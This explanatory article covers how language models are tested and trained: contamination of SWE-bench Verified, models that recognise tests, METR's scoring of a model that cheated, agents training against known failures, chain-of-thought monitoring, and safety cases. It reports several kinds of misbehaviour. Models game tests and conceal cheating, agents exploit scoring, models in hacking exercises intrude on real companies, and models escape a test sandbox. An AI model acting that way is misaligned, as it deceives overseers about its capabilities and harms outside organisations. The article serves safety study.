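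Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, also found that a model may misbehave badly on some questions and not on others. They tried different learning schedules but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could use the original model's internal activity to predict, to some extent, how well it would behave on particular questions after fine-tuning. If that works for other models, it could help developers decide where to look first for misbehaviour.

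For now, a developer who changes only the programming examples still needs to run new tests on other subjects as well. Checking that each example is correct for its purpose is not enough either. For instance, insecure code is legitimate training data for a security tool, but it might still affect how the model answers other questions.

### Test questions in the training data

A test of a language model is held out only if its questions and answers do not appear in the training text. This is difficult to ensure when the text comes from the internet and the test is public. The presence of test material in the training text is called contamination.

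SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a problem's description and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair that passes automatic tests. The original repairs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

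Contamination can hide tests that reject correct answers. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which had introduced the parameter that the tests required.

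The 59.4% does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the overall rate would be 16.4%, and a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for progress on sound problems. Tests that accept *wrong* answers are a greater concern for safety, but the audit was unlikely to find them in this sample because models tend to pass them.

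The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the test. Three experts had checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, so even a careful review can miss a lot.

Developers can reduce contamination by using problems written after the model's training data ends, much as one would test a failure predictor on data from later years. They can also pay experts to write private problems. OpenAI favours private problems but notes that writing them takes a lot of resources.

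### Models that recognise a test

Even an uncontaminated test may not show how a model behaves in use. Test prompts often differ from real ones, for example by mentioning an invented company or offering an oddly convenient chance to cheat. A model can learn to react to such clues, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. A larger test would only measure this wrong figure more precisely. Evaluation awareness undermines any statistical bound on the failure rate, because the model's behaviour depends on the differences between tests and real use.

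METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the test environment, cheated openly and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. METR might be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A good test result is therefore harder to interpret than it is for a stop-sign recogniser, where fewer misses on a sound test set are simply better.

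One remedy is to base tests on real incidents. OpenAI reports that improving a model on such tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

### One set of runs, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

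| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

An invented example shows why the results differ. Out of 100 attempts at long tasks, a model solves 30 honestly, fails 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates measures how many of the 40 tasks the model could have solved honestly. Excluding the 40 attempts also removes the most informative cases if the model cheats mainly on difficult tasks, and METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way.

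The best rule for counting cheating depends on what the estimate is used for. A company that wants to know whether it can rely on the model's work should count cheating as failure. But this rule may give a model that is both capable and dishonest a reassuringly low figure, which would mislead someone who wants to know how dangerous the model could be. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

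### Training against ten known failures

Can training reduce these failures? Chen and colleagues let AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of failure in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five tests per failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

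c = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, c is 0.5. The researchers combined the tests using the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. A method with c = 0.6 on two tests and 0 on the third has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents could not neglect any test. Training for the worst group has a similar purpose. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

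The main results do come from held-out tests, though not all of the headline comparisons do:

| Test | Who used it to choose methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five tests per failure | The agents | Scores rose for all ten failures |
| One hidden test per failure | Later the researchers, to pick methods for the final checks | The agents' top method beat the original model on all ten |
| Petri, in which an AI system holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | Nobody | Better on almost every failure and conversation length |

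Chen and colleagues point out that the hidden test became a validation set once they used it to pick methods, and that Petri was the final test. They also found that agents optimising for only one test did not produce a method that worked more generally.

The comparison with people is weaker. The agents' best method outscored the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures they addressed. But the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts on tests they were optimising for, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the agents.

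In another experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents used Petri to choose their method, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

Some agents also tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, a crude form of overfitting to a test set through repeated use.

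All this concerns failures that people can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research done by AI agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the agents do not sabotage it. The danger is greatest where people cannot easily judge the work. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason, and they list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

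### Keeping the reasoning out of the grade

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that is not visible in the answer. For example, a model might write that it will look for hidden answers, then submit a solution that appears normal.

Penalising such reasoning during training can hide cheating without stopping it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. If the grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can improve its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The reasoning doesn't mention cheating in either case, so the developers can't use it to tell which has happened.

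OpenAI therefore recommends withholding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The graders can still penalise cheating that shows in the model's actions, and monitors read the reasoning separately. Like a locked test set, the reasoning remains useful evidence only as long as training does not optimise it. METR also supports the practice, which does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete or honest but removes one training pressure towards concealment.

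### Tests that broke into real companies

Unlike testing a stop-sign recogniser on stored photographs, testing a system in the real world can hurt people, as Uber's fatal test drive showed. This risk now applies to language models that can operate computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into an invented company's computers and find hidden information. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the environment left it connected. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models got into the systems of three real organisations.

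- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the invented company's name. In four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation.
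- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These models mistook real situations for tests, the opposite of evaluation awareness. Training a model to behave well only when it believes the consequences are real would therefore be risky, even if developers could do it.

Anthropic sees the incidents more as an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. It says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence for this. The models did what they were told to do in the exercise, but Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went too far, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

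The six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500. If such incidents occurred independently at that rate, a developer who reviewed 1,500 runs would have a 94% chance of finding none. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Without the review, those intrusions would probably have remained unknown.

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Safety therefore depended entirely on the isolation of the test environment. The company concludes that developers should check every possible connection beforehand, monitor tests while they run, and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. Isolation can fail even when nobody leaves a connection open. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from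 a test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic began its review after that disclosure.

### Safety cases before training continues

Training and testing can do harm, so a safety argument made only just before release comes too late. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, also called an assurance case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

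Under the main guidelines listed by The Indian Express, developers would clean the training tasks so that cheating does not earn a high score, and would set limits on evaluation awareness above which they must stop. They would also attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions, and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

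Assurance cases are difficult to apply to general-purpose language models for two reasons. First, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", and a general-purpose model has no narrow context. This is less of a problem during a training run, when the developer controls what the model can reach. Second, the model changes throughout the run, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to a later one. The safety case therefore has to rest largely on isolation and monitoring, which the developer can test against the strongest existing models but not against the one that training will produce.

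One commentator, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. The post also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These are the company's own statements, and the reviews are internal.

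OpenAI has since proposed common standards for the industry. According to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

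To define the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. The measure needs no grader and no agreement on what a good answer is. But it says nothing directly about harm, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
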